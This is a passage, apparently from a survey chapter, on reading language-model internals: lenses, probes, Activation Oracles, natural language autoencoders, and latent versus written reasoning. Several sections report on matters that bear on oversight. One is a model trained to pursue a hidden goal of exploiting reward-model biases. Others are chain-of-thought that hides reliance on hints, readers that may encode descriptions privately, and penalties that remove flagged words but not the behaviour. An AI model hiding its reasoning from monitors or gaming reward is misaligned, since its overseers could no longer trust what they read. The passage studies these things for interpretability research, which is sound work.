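Nanda suggests several reasons why a middle layer might store "spider" in a direction that leads to the word "spider", even though the loss doesn't directly reward this. A model that takes several steps to answer a question has to store the intermediate results somewhere, and the residual stream is the only route between layers. Many *circuits*, meaning groups of components that carry out a particular computation, may need the same result, so it is efficient for them all to use the same direction. For example, one circuit might use "basketball" to predict a stadium and another to predict the name of a sport.

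This explains why the code is shared, but not why it should resemble the output's. One reason may be that the model often uses a concept to output the word for it, so some later layers already have to turn the concept into output. Nanda's other explanation is that the circuits must all use the same direction, though it doesn't matter much which, and any one training example updates only a few of them. If each example pushes the shared direction a slightly different way, most of the pushes cancel out. But a small pull towards the output word's direction would recur across examples, because the unembedding is the same in all of them.

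Suppose each of 10,000 examples pushes the direction by 1 unit at random and by 0.1 units towards the output word. The random pushes add up to a length of about 100, since their sum grows with the square root of the number of examples. The consistent pushes add up to 1,000. Even a weak preference for the output's direction could therefore outweigh the random pushes over a long training run. On this account, the loss gives the output directions their meaning, and that meaning spreads to the internal activations even though the loss contains no target for them.

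Decent evidence supports the shared code. Gurnee and colleagues swapped one country, month, animal or number for another and tested the same swap with different questions, such as those about a country's capital, language and continent. The correct new answer ranked first in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when they doubled the strength of the swap. Feedforward layers in the middle of the model also amplified lens directions about ten times as much as random ones, but gave no special boost to the directions in which individual neurons write.

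The coordination story is still a guess. Gurnee and colleagues found the structure in a base model, so text prediction is enough to produce it, but they don't know when in pretraining it appears. Following the directions through pretraining would be a much better test. Their own, simpler explanation is that a language model can act only by producing tokens, so a format close to the vocabulary needs little translation. They predict that models that also generate images could develop a visual part of the shared code. Nanda adds that a concept written by only one circuit and read by only one other may not use the shared code, in which case the lens could miss it.

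### Replications and remaining limits

Nanda tried the Jacobian lens on Qwen 3.6 27B with Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia, averaging over only 25 passages. This is a useful check because outsiders cannot inspect the weights of Anthropic's models. Nanda considers the core claims replicated, though individual results were mixed. Tests with other languages and misspelled words worked, and swapping the item the model was about to name had a weak effect in the expected direction. The results on planned rhymes and arithmetic did not replicate, which Nanda says could be due to experimental error or a less capable model.

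In the most important case, the two-step questions, swapping the final answer always worked better than swapping the intermediate concept. Nanda suspects that the questions were too easy and used pairs such as France and Paris, whose directions may be related in a simple way. That may be right, but then the best evidence for unspoken steps still comes from Claude.

A replication on GPT-2 failed. In the smallest version, the Jacobian lens ranked the model's own next token lower than the logit lens did at all 11 layers tested, and in the next larger version, at 22 of 23. Next-token prediction is a poor test of the Jacobian lens, which also did badly at it on Sonnet 4.5, and the logit lens works unusually well on GPT-2. But the Jacobian lens also did worse than the logit lens at predicting tokens up to five positions ahead, where averaging over later positions should have helped it. The replication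 didn't look for unspoken intermediate steps, so it doesn't contradict the main result, but it suggests the method may not suit small models.

*Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales* (2026) also found that results depend on the model. It tested whether a lens could tell dogs from cats on the relevant patches of images fed into language models. In a model with 743 billion parameters, tested on only twelve images, the Jacobian lens could do so from the first layer, while the logit lens was unreliable before about layer 50. In three Qwen models with 4 to 14 billion parameters, the Jacobian lens was weak, and the logit lens did better in late layers.

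#### Silence in the early layers

In roughly the first third of Sonnet 4.5's layers, the Jacobian lens mostly gives noise. Either these layers don't yet contain concepts the model could name, or the lens can't find them. An experiment that didn't depend on the lens suggests that the activations do change at about that depth. Gurnee and colleagues blended the input vectors of two country names in varying proportions. In early layers, the activation changed smoothly with the proportions. From about layer 38, it stayed close to one country or the other and switched abruptly between them.

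But a forum post, *R-lens making J-lens more faithful on early layers*, shows that the lens itself is partly responsible for empty readings in early layers. The R-lens changes how backpropagation treats normalisation and the feedforward layers, for example by holding the normalisation factor constant, so that fewer errors build up on the way back. In a question about the country where sushi originated, it found "Japan" at layer 2, compared with layer 14 for the original lens. The improvement grew with model size, though the smallest models showed none. Removing the directions found by the R-lens also lowered accuracy more than removing the original ones on nearly all the models tested. Such early readings may not show reasoning, since "sushi" and "Japan" are closely associated words, but they do show that a lens finding nothing in a layer is only weak evidence that nothing is there.

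Using a single average Jacobian for all of a layer's activations may also introduce error. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) describes a version that sorts each layer's activations into eight groups, averages the Jacobian within each group, and combines the results using learned weights.

#### One token at a time

Like the logit lens, the Jacobian lens can output only single tokens, so when Sonnet 4.5 read the blackmail scenario, "blackmail" appeared as "black". Even a complete list of tokens doesn't show how the concepts relate. "Spider", "legs" and "eight" might belong to a correct fact about spiders or to three separate thoughts.

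The concepts a lens can show therefore depend partly on how the developers split text into tokens. Qwen's vocabulary contains some whole Chinese phrases as single tokens, including one that means "what does it mean". Nanda and colleagues found that such tokens ranked high on puns, crossword clues and other ambiguous text. Pushing activations away from these tokens' directions made the model less likely to recognise a pun, though removing the directions had little effect. Nanda calls the results preliminary and suspects that English-language models have similar concepts that no single token expresses.

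Gurnee and colleagues tried to get around the limit with a *template lens* for about 12,700 common words. For each word, they had Claude write passages that lead up to it, averaged the activations just before the word would appear, and found the direction that best separated them from the activations for other words. The lens could identify "blackmail" and "photosynthesis" as whole words, and it worked about equally well for words of one to four tokens. But like the tuned lens, it sometimes jumped ahead to the answer. Its directions come from passages where the model is about to say the word, so it too learns from what predicts the output.

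## Training a reader on a frozen model: probes and models that describe activations

The template lens learns from passages for which researchers already know the coming word. The same approach works for any property that people can label, including properties that can't be named with a single token. The simplest reader of this kind is a *linear probe*, a small classifier trained on the activations of a frozen model. Because the model's weights stay fixed, it cannot adapt to the probe, but it could if developers trained it on the probe's score.

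Suppose researchers want a probe for French. They run the model on many passages, record one activation $h$ from each, and label it 1 if the passage is in French and 0 if not. The probe computes

$$p = \sigma(w\cdot h + b), \quad\text{where } \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

and training adjusts only $w$ and $b$ to lower the cross-entropy between $p$ and the label. The score $p$ is therefore a supervised quantity. If the probe fits well, about 70% of the training activations that score 0.7 come from French passages. But this also depends on the mix of training passages. If half of them were French, a score of 0.7 means odds of 7 to 3. If researchers then apply the probe to text where only one passage in a hundred is French, the odds shrink by a factor of 99, and the same score means a chance of about 2%.

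The labels give meaning to the probe's score but not to the activation itself. Take the activation $(2, 1)$ from the re-encoding example and a probe with $w = (1, 0)$ and $b = 0$, which gives a score of $\sigma(2)$, or 0.88. After the 90-degree rotation the activation is $(-1, 2)$, and the old probe gives 0.27. A new probe trained on the same labels could learn $w = (0, 1)$ and give 0.88 again. Both probes measure French, but from different coordinates. Labels can also fit more than one property. If every French passage in the training set came from a novel and every English one from a newspaper, a probe for literary style would fit the labels just as well.

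### What a probe can extract and what the model uses

A probe may be accurate because the activation represents the property, or because the probe has learned to infer the property from something else, such as the identity of the word. To tell these apart, Hewitt and Liang (2019) trained probes to predict each word's part of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model, in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They also trained probes on a *control task*, in which each word was randomly assigned one of the 45 part-of-speech tags and kept it wherever it appeared, so every "dog" might be tagged as an adverb. Grammar doesn't help predict these tags, so a probe can only memorise them word by word. They defined a probe's *selectivity* as its accuracy on the real tags minus its accuracy on the random ones.

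| Probe | Accuracy on parts of speech | Accuracy on random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Network with 1,000 hidden neurons | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Network with 10 hidden neurons | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large network's 97.3% accuracy is weak evidence about ELMo, because that probe could learn almost any assignment of tags to words. Layers can also rank differently by selectivity than by accuracy. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). The first layer's higher accuracy may only mean that words are easier to identify there.

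*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that success on random tags must come from the probe alone. Its probe reached 74.5% on them, although the paper's other tests suggested that this probe learned little by itself. The objection seems right, since a probe can easily memorise random tags only if the activation makes words easy to tell apart.

Later work adapts the control to the shortcut a probe seems most likely to take. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predicted whether patching in a hidden state from a chain of reasoning would succeed. Early states succeeded more often, so a probe could have done well by recognising a state's position. The control therefore shuffled the labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes did better than their controls. In Llama 3.1 8B, the probes' chance of ranking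 a successful state above an unsuccessful one was on average 0.284 higher than the controls'.

Control tasks test the probe, and even a perfectly selective probe may find information that the model never uses. To test for use, researchers have to intervene, as with the lenses. For example, they can remove the probe's direction,

$$h' = h - \frac{w\cdot h}{w\cdot w}\,w$$

which makes the linear probe give every activation the same score, and then see whether the model's output changes. In the Spanish experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the language was readable during both tasks, but the model used the readable part for only one.

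### Models trained to answer questions about activations

Researchers train a probe to answer one question, which they choose beforehand. *LatentQA*, which Pan and colleagues introduced in 2024, instead trains a language model, the reader, to answer many questions about activations. As Barez and colleagues describe the method, a proprietary language model writes prompts that give the target model some attribute, such as talking like a pirate, along with questions and answers about that attribute. The reader then receives the target's activations and a question such as "What is the assistant's tone?", and is trained to give the answer that the proprietary model wrote.

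Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained such readers on a wider range of tasks. An Activation Oracle is a fine-tuned copy of the target model. Its prompt contains a placeholder token for each activation $v$, and after an early layer the program changes the placeholder's vector $h$ to

$$h' = h + \lVert h\rVert\,\frac{v}{\lVert v\rVert}$$

so the added part always has the same length as $h$. The roughly one million training examples included LatentQA's questions, yes/no questions from seven classification datasets, and a task of predicting up to 20 tokens before or after the activations.

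Both methods train the reader to match target answers in ordinary English. A reader that described playful conversations as "formal" would have a high loss, so training keeps the words close to their usual meaning. The answers are less certain to be true, because researchers can only train on questions whose answers they know from the text or the prompt. If the activation doesn't determine the answer, the loss still favours the most plausible one. Karvonen and colleagues note that their oracles often guess wrong and seldom express doubt.

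The oracles had to identify facts that other models had learned in fine-tuning and that appeared nowhere in the prompt. In one test, 20 versions of Gemma 2 9B each gave hints about a secret word without saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. In a second test, Llama 3.3 70B followed a concealed instruction, which the oracle identified 59% of the time, compared with 52% for the best earlier method. In a third, models had learned facts about invented people, such as Maria Silva's favourite food. Given activations from "My name is Maria Silva", the oracles for open models were right about 14% of the time, compared with about 5% for untrained readers. The oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 was right 35% of the time.

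The oracles trained only on activations from the original models, so they could not have learned these facts during their own training. The results are good evidence that the oracles get some hidden information from activations. But an auditor who relied on the oracle for the secret word would be wrong about four times in five.

### Describing an activation well enough to rebuild it

For most of what an activation contains, nobody knows the right answer to train on. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, avoid this problem by scoring a description on how well it allows another model to rebuild the activation. A *natural language autoencoder* (NLA) consists of two models that start as copies of the target. The *verbalizer* $V$ turns an activation $h$ into a text $z$ of up to about 500 tokens,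 and the *reconstructor* $R$ turns the text back into a vector. Training lowers the average squared error

$$\lVert h - R(z)\rVert^2$$

The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression, and the verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning, which rewards it more for a smaller reconstruction error. Reconstruction quality is the fraction of the activations' variance that the pair recovers. It is 0 for always guessing the average activation and 1 for a perfect copy. The autoencoders for three Claude models reached 0.6 to 0.8.

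In this design the activation has a target and the words have none. The description is an intermediate step in a larger network, so the network can re-encode it much as it can re-encode a hidden activation. Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, proves this with a cancellation like the one for matrices. Let $s$ be any reversible rewriting of texts, for example one that swaps "reward" and "penalty" throughout. If the verbalizer applies $s$ and the reconstructor undoes it, then

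$$(R\circ s^{-1})\circ(s\circ V) = R\circ V$$

The pair rebuilds every activation exactly as before, so no reconstruction score can show that people who read the descriptions will now mistake rewards for penalties.

The words in the descriptions get their ordinary meaning mainly from how training starts. Before reinforcement learning, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues fine-tuned both models on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5, which they asked to imagine what a language model would be thinking about at the end of a text. In some early runs without this fine-tuning, the descriptions became garbled even though reconstruction improved. A KL penalty also helped keep the descriptions readable.

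The warm start teaches the verbalizer a way of writing, but the summaries are guesses about a model's thoughts, and the forum post *how robust are natural language autoencoders* lists this as a weakness of the method. Denamganaï cites an experiment by Zhang and Turner in which the warm start taught an NLA to make implausible claims. That NLA recovered almost as much of the variance as a standard NLA (0.68 compared with 0.70), although a judge found only 0.7% of its claims plausible, compared with 7.6% for the standard NLA.

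There is little sign so far that NLAs develop a private code. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the descriptions, reordered their points or translated them into French, reconstruction became only slightly worse. This rules out a code that depends on exact wording, but a code that consistently swapped two meanings would survive translation. Denamganaï therefore gave the descriptions to the reconstructor from a different NLA, which would not have learned the same swap. For Qwen2.5-7B, it distinguished true accounts of a conversation from false ones no worse than the original reconstructor did. For Gemma 3 12B, the original reconstructor did 12 percentage points better on one version of the test, so that NLA may use some private conventions.

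False details are a more common problem. Given a passage about Korean historical records, a verbalizer named a chronicle that the passage didn't mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about a text's theme were true more often than specific claims, and that true claims were more likely to recur at neighbouring tokens. The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training. Deleting true claims hurt reconstruction more than deleting false ones did, but the difference was too noisy to check individual claims. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) also describes false claims whose wording helps reconstruction. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) objects in its title that a description can single out an activation without being true of it.

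### Answers that come from the reader

A reader can also be right without using much of the activation. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) compared a LatentQA reader with an ordinary model that saw only the original text, on questions such as which currency a country uses. When both were versions of Llama 3.1 8B, each was right 64% of the time on average. With Ministral 8B, the text-only model did better, at 68% against 61%. Li and colleagues also trained a model to rebuild the input text from activations. Answers based on the rebuilt text were about as accurate as the LatentQA reader's on most of the questions. A reader could therefore succeed by *text inversion*, recovering the text and answering from its own knowledge.

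Li and colleagues also taught a reader about invented people with invented favourite foods and drinks, then gave it activations from a model that had never seen these facts. A faithful reader should have scored zero, but the LatentQA reader gave the invented answers between 12% and 45% of the time, depending on the attribute. Lucky guesses explain part of this, since each attribute had at most ten possible answers, but even those guesses came from the reader, not the activations. When only the target model had learned such facts, readers scored zero.

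The oracles' success with Maria Silva is a partial reply, because Karvonen and colleagues had shuffled the facts so that a name gave no clue to them. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) has a clearer one. It applied a verbalizer trained on a base model to three fine-tuned versions of that model, each with a different secret word. The text and the verbalizer's weights were the same each time, but the verbalizer gave three different answers, so the difference must have come from the activations. A reader can therefore report what is in an activation, but it can also make things up, and researchers need ways to tell which it is doing.

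### Bottlenecks and interventions

One approach is to limit the information that reaches the part of the reader that writes the answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues mention explainers by Huang and others that first reduce the activation to a few learned concepts and answer questions only from those. Researchers can then check which concepts an answer came from. This bottleneck limits what the reader gets from the activation, but a language model that receives "France" and "capital" can still add "Paris" from its own knowledge. An NLA's description is also a bottleneck because it is too short for the verbalizer to copy all of a long input, though the verbalizer does sometimes quote sentences word for word.

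An NLA can also be used to change a model's activations, because its reconstructor can turn an edited description into a vector. Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and the description at the line break mentioned "rabbit". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed the rabbit words to mouse words, passed both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the two vectors to the model's activation. About half the time, this worked, and the model wrote lines such as "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse".

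Adding a vector built from the word "mouse" might just make "mouse" more likely, so a second experiment is more convincing. In it, the user asked for an odd number, but the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even ones, and the model usually gave an even number. After the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description, the model gave odd numbers more often than after they added a random vector. The edit mentioned neither the answer nor oddness, so the description had probably captured something that the model used to choose its number. But the setup was fragile, and the behaviour apparently didn't replicate through Anthropic's public interface.

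Similar checks are possible when nobody can observe the truth directly. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues counted how often descriptions of Opus 4.6's activations suggested that the model thought it was being tested. The count rose in all six evaluations when they added a vector associated with being tested, and fell when they subtracted it. They warn that a rate of 20% does not mean the model believes it is being tested 20% of the time. The rate had no target in training, so it is useful only for comparisons.

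### Tests with known answers

Denamganaï tested NLA descriptions using short accounts of real conversations. Each true account appeared beside up to eight false ones that differed from it in one or two claims. A language model ranked the accounts using only an NLA's description of one activation from the end of the conversation. For Qwen2.5-7B, the ranking put the true account above 61.5% of the false ones. With a description from the wrong conversation, the figure was still 56.3%, because the accounts themselves contained clues. The right description therefore closed $(0.615 - 0.563)/(1 - 0.563)$, or 12%, of the gap between that baseline and a perfect score.

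| What the judge could read | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|
| The conversation itself | 99.7% |
| NLA description, Qwen2.5-7B | 12% |
| NLA description, Gemma 3 12B | 26% |
| Activation Oracle's answer, Gemma 3 12B | 19% |
| Logit lens tokens, either model | At most 7% |

The descriptions were much better at showing which conversation an activation came from. For Qwen, the true account beat 86% of the false accounts that described other conversations. This would be expected from training that rewards text for identifying an activation but not for ruling out a similar, false account. The readers' limitations may not fully explain the low scores, since a single activation may not preserve every detail of a conversation, and a linear probe on the same activations closed only 17% of the gap. The oracle also received one general request, "Describe this text.", instead of the specific questions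 it was built for.

Denamganaï's second test concerned the model's own processing. Qwen2.5-7B answered multiple-choice questions that included a hint pointing to one option, and a separate run without the hint showed whether the hint had caused the answer. A linear probe could detect from the activation whether it had. The NLA's descriptions never mentioned the hint, and no method that relied on them closed more than 8% of the gap. The activation therefore contained information that the descriptions left out. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) makes the same distinction for oracles, which may fail to report a concept that the activation contains.

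Results are better for some other kinds of hidden knowledge. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) asked Qwen3-8B to judge a blogger's age, a book's period and an essay writer's native language. For almost every phrasing of the questions, Qwen did better with NLA descriptions of its own activations than with the text itself. This answers part of Li and colleagues' criticism, because the descriptions beat the text-only baseline here. The clues must have been in the text, though, and the stronger Claude Opus 4.8 did much better than Qwen from the text alone.

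NLAs can also help uncover a hidden goal. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had AI agents investigate a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that secretly exploited supposed biases of the models used to score it, for instance by putting chocolate in recipes. Agents with an NLA could identify the goal without seeing the training data, while sparse autoencoders did not reliably help. But the NLA had started as a copy of the fine-tuned model and so shared its knowledge of those biases, which makes it unclear how much of the answer came from the activations.

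More training does not necessarily make descriptions more informative. Bazzani and Mossing found that every test score improved in the first 100 training steps. After that, descriptions became worse at revealing a book's period or the method behind a maths answer, even as reconstruction kept improving. They then added a reward for claims a judge could verify and a penalty for claims it could disprove. Fifty steps of this training made the checkable claims substantially more accurate, but using the reward and penalty throughout training made the descriptions vague. Although the judge can check claims about the text, training still has no known answer to compare with a claim about what the model intends.

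## Reasoning steps written as text or kept as vectors

Most current models reason before they answer, usually in text called a *chain of thought*. After the model generates each token, the program feeds that token's embedding back in, so later steps can build on earlier ones. Some experimental models instead use *latent reasoning*, in which an activation is fed back in as the next input and only the answer is written as text. This is attractive because a vector can hold far more information than a token. One token from a vocabulary of 50,000 carries at most about 16 bits, while an activation has hundreds or thousands of numbers.

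Both kinds of model can work through the same steps, such as 3 + 5 = 8 and then 8 × 2 = 16. People might be able to read a step because it is a token or because training gave it a target, and comparing the two kinds of model helps to separate these explanations.

### Where written reasoning gets its meaning

Pretraining text contains many worked solutions and arguments, and the cross-entropy loss measures how well the model predicts each token of them. A model that predicted "add" where people write "subtract" would have a high loss on that word. Fine-tuning on written solutions works the same way, so it also trains the model to match the written reasoning steps.

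Reinforcement learning on the final answer removes that target. Let $x$ be a question, $z$ a chain of thought and $y$ the correct answer. If a correct answer earns one point, the average reward is

$$\pi(y\mid x)=\sum_z \pi(z\mid x)\,\pi(y\mid x,z)$$

The sum is over every possible chain of thought $z$, and it doesn't depend on what the words in $z$ mean to people. So a model could swap "add" and "subtract" in its reasoning without losing reward, much as a natural language autoencoder could swap "reward" and "penalty".

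The swap is harder to produce through training than to construct directly, though. A model that changed how it writes its reasoning steps but not how it reads them would misread them and lose reward, so the way it already reads probably preserves much of the old meaning. A KL penalty towards the base model also helps preserve that meaning by giving the reasoning tokens a target again.

Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, prove that fine-tuning on written solutions limits how far a model can drift from human language, but rewarding correct answers does not. They also prove that any limit on drift lowers the highest reward a model can reach, and conclude that developers may be unable to keep reasoning readable without losing performance.

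That conclusion depends heavily on their measure of drift, which is the KL divergence of the model from human text, counting the reasoning and the answer together. Suppose people give answer A 70% of the time and answer B 30%, and a model keeps its reasoning exactly as people would write it but gives A 99% of the time. Its drift is 0.78 nats. At 99.99% the drift is 2.15 nats, and it grows without limit as the probability of A approaches 1, even though the reasoning hasn't changed. Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that all the drift can come from the answers, but maintain that it still counts as language drift. The proof about answer-only rewards is more informative, although it shows only that such rewards allow illegible reasoning, not that they produce it.

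### How legible and faithful the reasoning is

Some models trained this way do write strangely. DeepSeek's R1-Zero mixed English and Chinese in its reasoning, and a penalty for mixing languages made the reasoning more readable but lowered the model's performance. This is more direct evidence of a trade-off than the theorem is. When the research organisation METR evaluated GPT-5, the model's reasoning on a coding task included fragments such as "Ear illusions". In their experiments, Sullivan and Koller found more drift under reinforcement learning than under fine-tuning when the task required something the base model could not already do. Separate runs from the same starting model, on the same data, developed different quirks, as one would expect if the reward does not determine the wording.

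Sullivan and Koller also cite a 2025 result by Jose, who removed the illegible passages from frontier models' reasoning and found that performance fell considerably. They infer that the passages were legible to the models, but a passage can improve performance without meaning anything. Engels, McDougall and colleagues (2026) mention in *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* that recent models do better at mathematics when given meaningless filler tokens, presumably because each token lets the network do more computation.

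Legible reasoning can also be *unfaithful*, meaning it doesn't describe what produced the answer. Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2026), in *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?*, measured this with hints. They had the user suggest the correct answer in a sentence added to each question. They counted a model as relying on the hint if it gave that answer with the hint and a different one without it. They used versions of Llama 3.2 1B that they had fine-tuned to exploit hints, so the results don't show how often ordinary models do this.

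On school mathematics, 79% of the hint-driven answers contradicted the last step of the model's calculation, compared with 4% of the other answers. A reader could therefore easily tell that the reasoning was unfaithful. On commonsense questions, the reasoning failed to mention the chosen option in only 26% of hint-driven cases, compared with 7% of the others. A calculation leads to one number, but a model can argue plausibly for several answers to a commonsense question.

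Developers can train the reasoning directly during reinforcement learning. *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) uses judgements from a separate language model to train a model to write reasoning that monitors can use. But penalising flagged reasoning can remove the flagged words without removing the behaviour.

### What Coconut and CODI feed back

*Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (2024) introduced Coconut, short for "chain of continuous thought". In its latent mode, the program takes the final-layer vector at the current position and uses it as the next input embedding, without choosing a token. Training begins with ordinary written solutions and replaces one more written step with vectors at each stage. If a solution has steps $s_1,\dots,s_M$ and $h_k$ is the vector that stands in for the first $k$, then the loss at stage $k$, in the notation of *Capabilities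 and Fundamental Limits of Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026), is the average of

$$-\log p(s_{k+1},\dots,s_M \mid h_k, x)$$

By the last stage, the loss covers only the answer. The Coconut paper stresses that the loss trains each vector to help predict what comes later, not to preserve the step it replaced.

*CODI* (2025) trains one model as both teacher and student. The teacher writes out its reasoning as text, while the student reasons in a fixed number of vectors, typically six. The loss has one term for the teacher's text, one for the student's answer, and a third that pulls the student's activation at a single token, the colon just before the answer, towards the teacher's activation there. The loss sets no target for the six vectors themselves. It does set one for the activation at the colon, but that target is another activation, in an encoding that nobody chose.

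### What lenses and probes recover

*Can we interpret latent reasoning using current mechanistic interpretability tools?* (Cywinski, Bussmann and colleagues, December 2025) examined a CODI model based on Llama 3.2 1B. In one problem, a team of 3 recruits 5 new members, and then every member recruits 2 more people. The steps are 3 + 5 = 8, 8 × 2 = 16 and 8 + 16 = 24. The logit lens showed 8 at the third vector and 16 at the fifth, and it showed the intermediate values at the same two vectors across a thousand similar problems.

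To test whether the model used these values, the researchers replaced vectors with averages from other problems. Replacing the third or fifth vector lowered accuracy when the new vector represented a different value, but made no difference when the value was the same. When they gave the fifth vector a new value, the answer changed to match it far more often than with a random vector, though not in most cases. The model could also work out part of the answer directly from the question. When the researchers blurred the numbers in the question, the model almost never answered correctly. Adding vectors from other problems with the right intermediate values then raised accuracy to about 20%, compared with 55% normally. The original vectors did no better, so the intermediate values were apparently most of what mattered in them.

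These vectors come from the final layer, so the lens gives the token the model would write if it had to write one. The student's loss doesn't require that token to make sense, but the teacher uses the same weights, and its final-layer vectors have to predict written steps. This probably explains much of the lens's success. In a small independent study, *Latent reasoning sprint 1 tuned lens and logit lens on CODI*, tuned-lens translators fitted to ordinary text tokens worked better on CODI's vectors than translators fitted to the vectors themselves, which is consistent with this explanation.

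In *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026) looked for complete solutions in the vectors of Coconut and CODI models. They took the top ten lens tokens at each vector and searched backwards from the answer for the numbers in a known correct solution. When the model had answered correctly, they found a complete solution 65–93% of the time. This search could take some numbers from the question. When it could not, the rate fell to 8–17% for three of the four models, because their vectors mostly held results and not the numbers used to compute them. The method found solutions to unrelated problems only 2–8% of the time, even when counting the best of five tries, so its matches were not just chance. When the model had answered wrongly, the method found a correct solution 24–36% of the time.

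Researchers usually won't know the right solution in advance, so Dilgren and Wiegreffe also built candidate steps from the lens tokens. They tested each step by changing a number in the question and checking whether the vector's top number changed accordingly. For the Coconut model based on GPT-2, they could verify a full solution for 93% of correct answers if each step had to pass one of three such tests, and for 67% if it had to pass all three. They warn that these results may depend on both methods learning from written solutions. *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* (2026) also found intermediate results in CODI but, according to Dilgren and Wiegreffe, only for problems with fewer than three hops.

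#### Vectors the model hardly needs

On two logic tasks, Dilgren and Wiegreffe's models nearly always gave the same answer with or without vectors. Earlier researchers had credited Coconut's success on these tasks to a parallel search through possible paths. When Dilgren and Wiegreffe trained a single model to answer both ways on the same data, the vectors' advantage almost disappeared.

In *How Do Latent Reasoning Methods Perform Under Weak and Strong Supervision?*, Cui, Dai and colleagues (2026) added noise to the reasoning vectors of a Coconut model based on Llama. The noise was about a hundred times as large as the vectors, but the model still solved about 20% of school mathematics problems, compared with 34% without noise. The same treatment of the last written reasoning token reduced accuracy almost to zero. If a model can do without a vector, we learn little from reading that vector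 with a lens about how the model reached its answer.

### SIM-CoT: a written target for every vector

Coconut's training can collapse when the model uses more vectors. *SIM-CoT* (Wei, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a run in which accuracy fell to 12.5% after the fifth vector was added. The vectors had become nearly identical, with an average distance of 4.2 between them, compared with 28.3 in a successful run. The lens showed mostly numbers in them and almost no operators such as plus and minus.

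SIM-CoT adds a target for each step. A second language model, the *decoder*, receives the vector $z_k$ and has to write the $k$-th step of the solution, $s_k$. The extra loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{step}} = -\sum_k \log p_{\text{decoder}}(s_k\mid z_k)$$

The gradient passes through the decoder into the vector and on into the main model, so each vector has to contain enough information to write its step. The model doesn't need the decoder to answer questions, but researchers can keep it as a reader. Accuracy on school mathematics, in percent, improved in every case:

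| Base model | Written reasoning | Coconut | Coconut with SIM-CoT | CODI | CODI with SIM-CoT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 42.7 | 36.6 | 44.8 | 42.0 | 42.6 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 58.4 | 33.2 | 42.2 | 52.7 | 56.1 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 71.5 | not reported | not reported | 60.8 | 62.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 71.7 | not reported | not reported | 61.1 | 64.1 |

SIM-CoT clearly beats written reasoning only when used with GPT-2 and Coconut. With the 8-billion-parameter model, it remains 7.6 points behind. For the 1-billion-parameter model, larger decoders with 3 and 8 billion parameters lowered accuracy to about 50%, below the 52.7% without SIM-CoT.

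The decoded steps can be very clear. In one example about 120 watermelons, the decoder wrote 0.3 × 120 = 36 for the first vector, and the following vectors gave 84, 63 and the correct answer, 21. But the loss supervises the decoder's words without specifying how the vectors encode each step, so people can read the steps only because the decoder adapts to that encoding as the model trains.

Ferreira and colleagues tested whether the decoder helps to detect reliance on hints. They trained classifiers on different kinds of evidence and measured how often each one ranked a hint-driven answer above another answer, where 0.5 is chance. These are the results on two datasets that neither the models nor the classifiers had trained on:

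| Model | Evidence | Mathematics (SVAMP) | Social questions (SIQA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written reasoning | Reasoning and answer | 0.89 | 0.64 |
| Written reasoning | Activations | 0.91 | 0.76 |
| CODI | Answer alone | 0.81 | 0.64 |
| CODI | Logit lens tokens | 0.83 | 0.63 |
| CODI | Activations | 0.87 | 0.74 |
| SIM-CoT | Answer alone | 0.78 | 0.62 |
| SIM-CoT | Decoder's text | 0.74 | 0.63 |
| SIM-CoT | Activations | 0.85 | 0.53 |

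The decoder's text was no better than the answer alone. On the commonsense questions used for training, the decoder produced a similar uninformative phrase beginning with "People" for every vector. One likely reason is that the model didn't need its vectors for these questions, so they contained little about each question and the decoder produced a common opening. Cross-entropy training would favour that, just as it favours a constant guess from a tuned lens that can't distinguish contexts.

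Supervision didn't guarantee that the model used its vectors, either. In Cui and colleagues' noise test on a logic task, SIM-CoT was largely unaffected. Only CoLaR, which trains each vector to match an average over several written tokens, lost much accuracy. The researchers also found that stronger supervision made a vector less able to hold several possible next steps at once.

### Vectors made from token probabilities

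DiffusionGemma, which Google DeepMind released in 2026, keeps vectors in its reasoning but builds them from the vocabulary. It is a *text diffusion model*, so it starts with a block of random tokens and revises the whole block up to 48 times. Between revisions it passes on the current tokens and, for each position, a vector

$$\mathrm{softmax}(\ell)\,W_E$$

where $\ell$ holds the logits for that position and $W_E$ is the embedding matrix. If the model gives "Paris" 70% and "Rome" 30%, the vector is 0.7 times the embedding of "Paris" plus 0.3 times that of "Rome".

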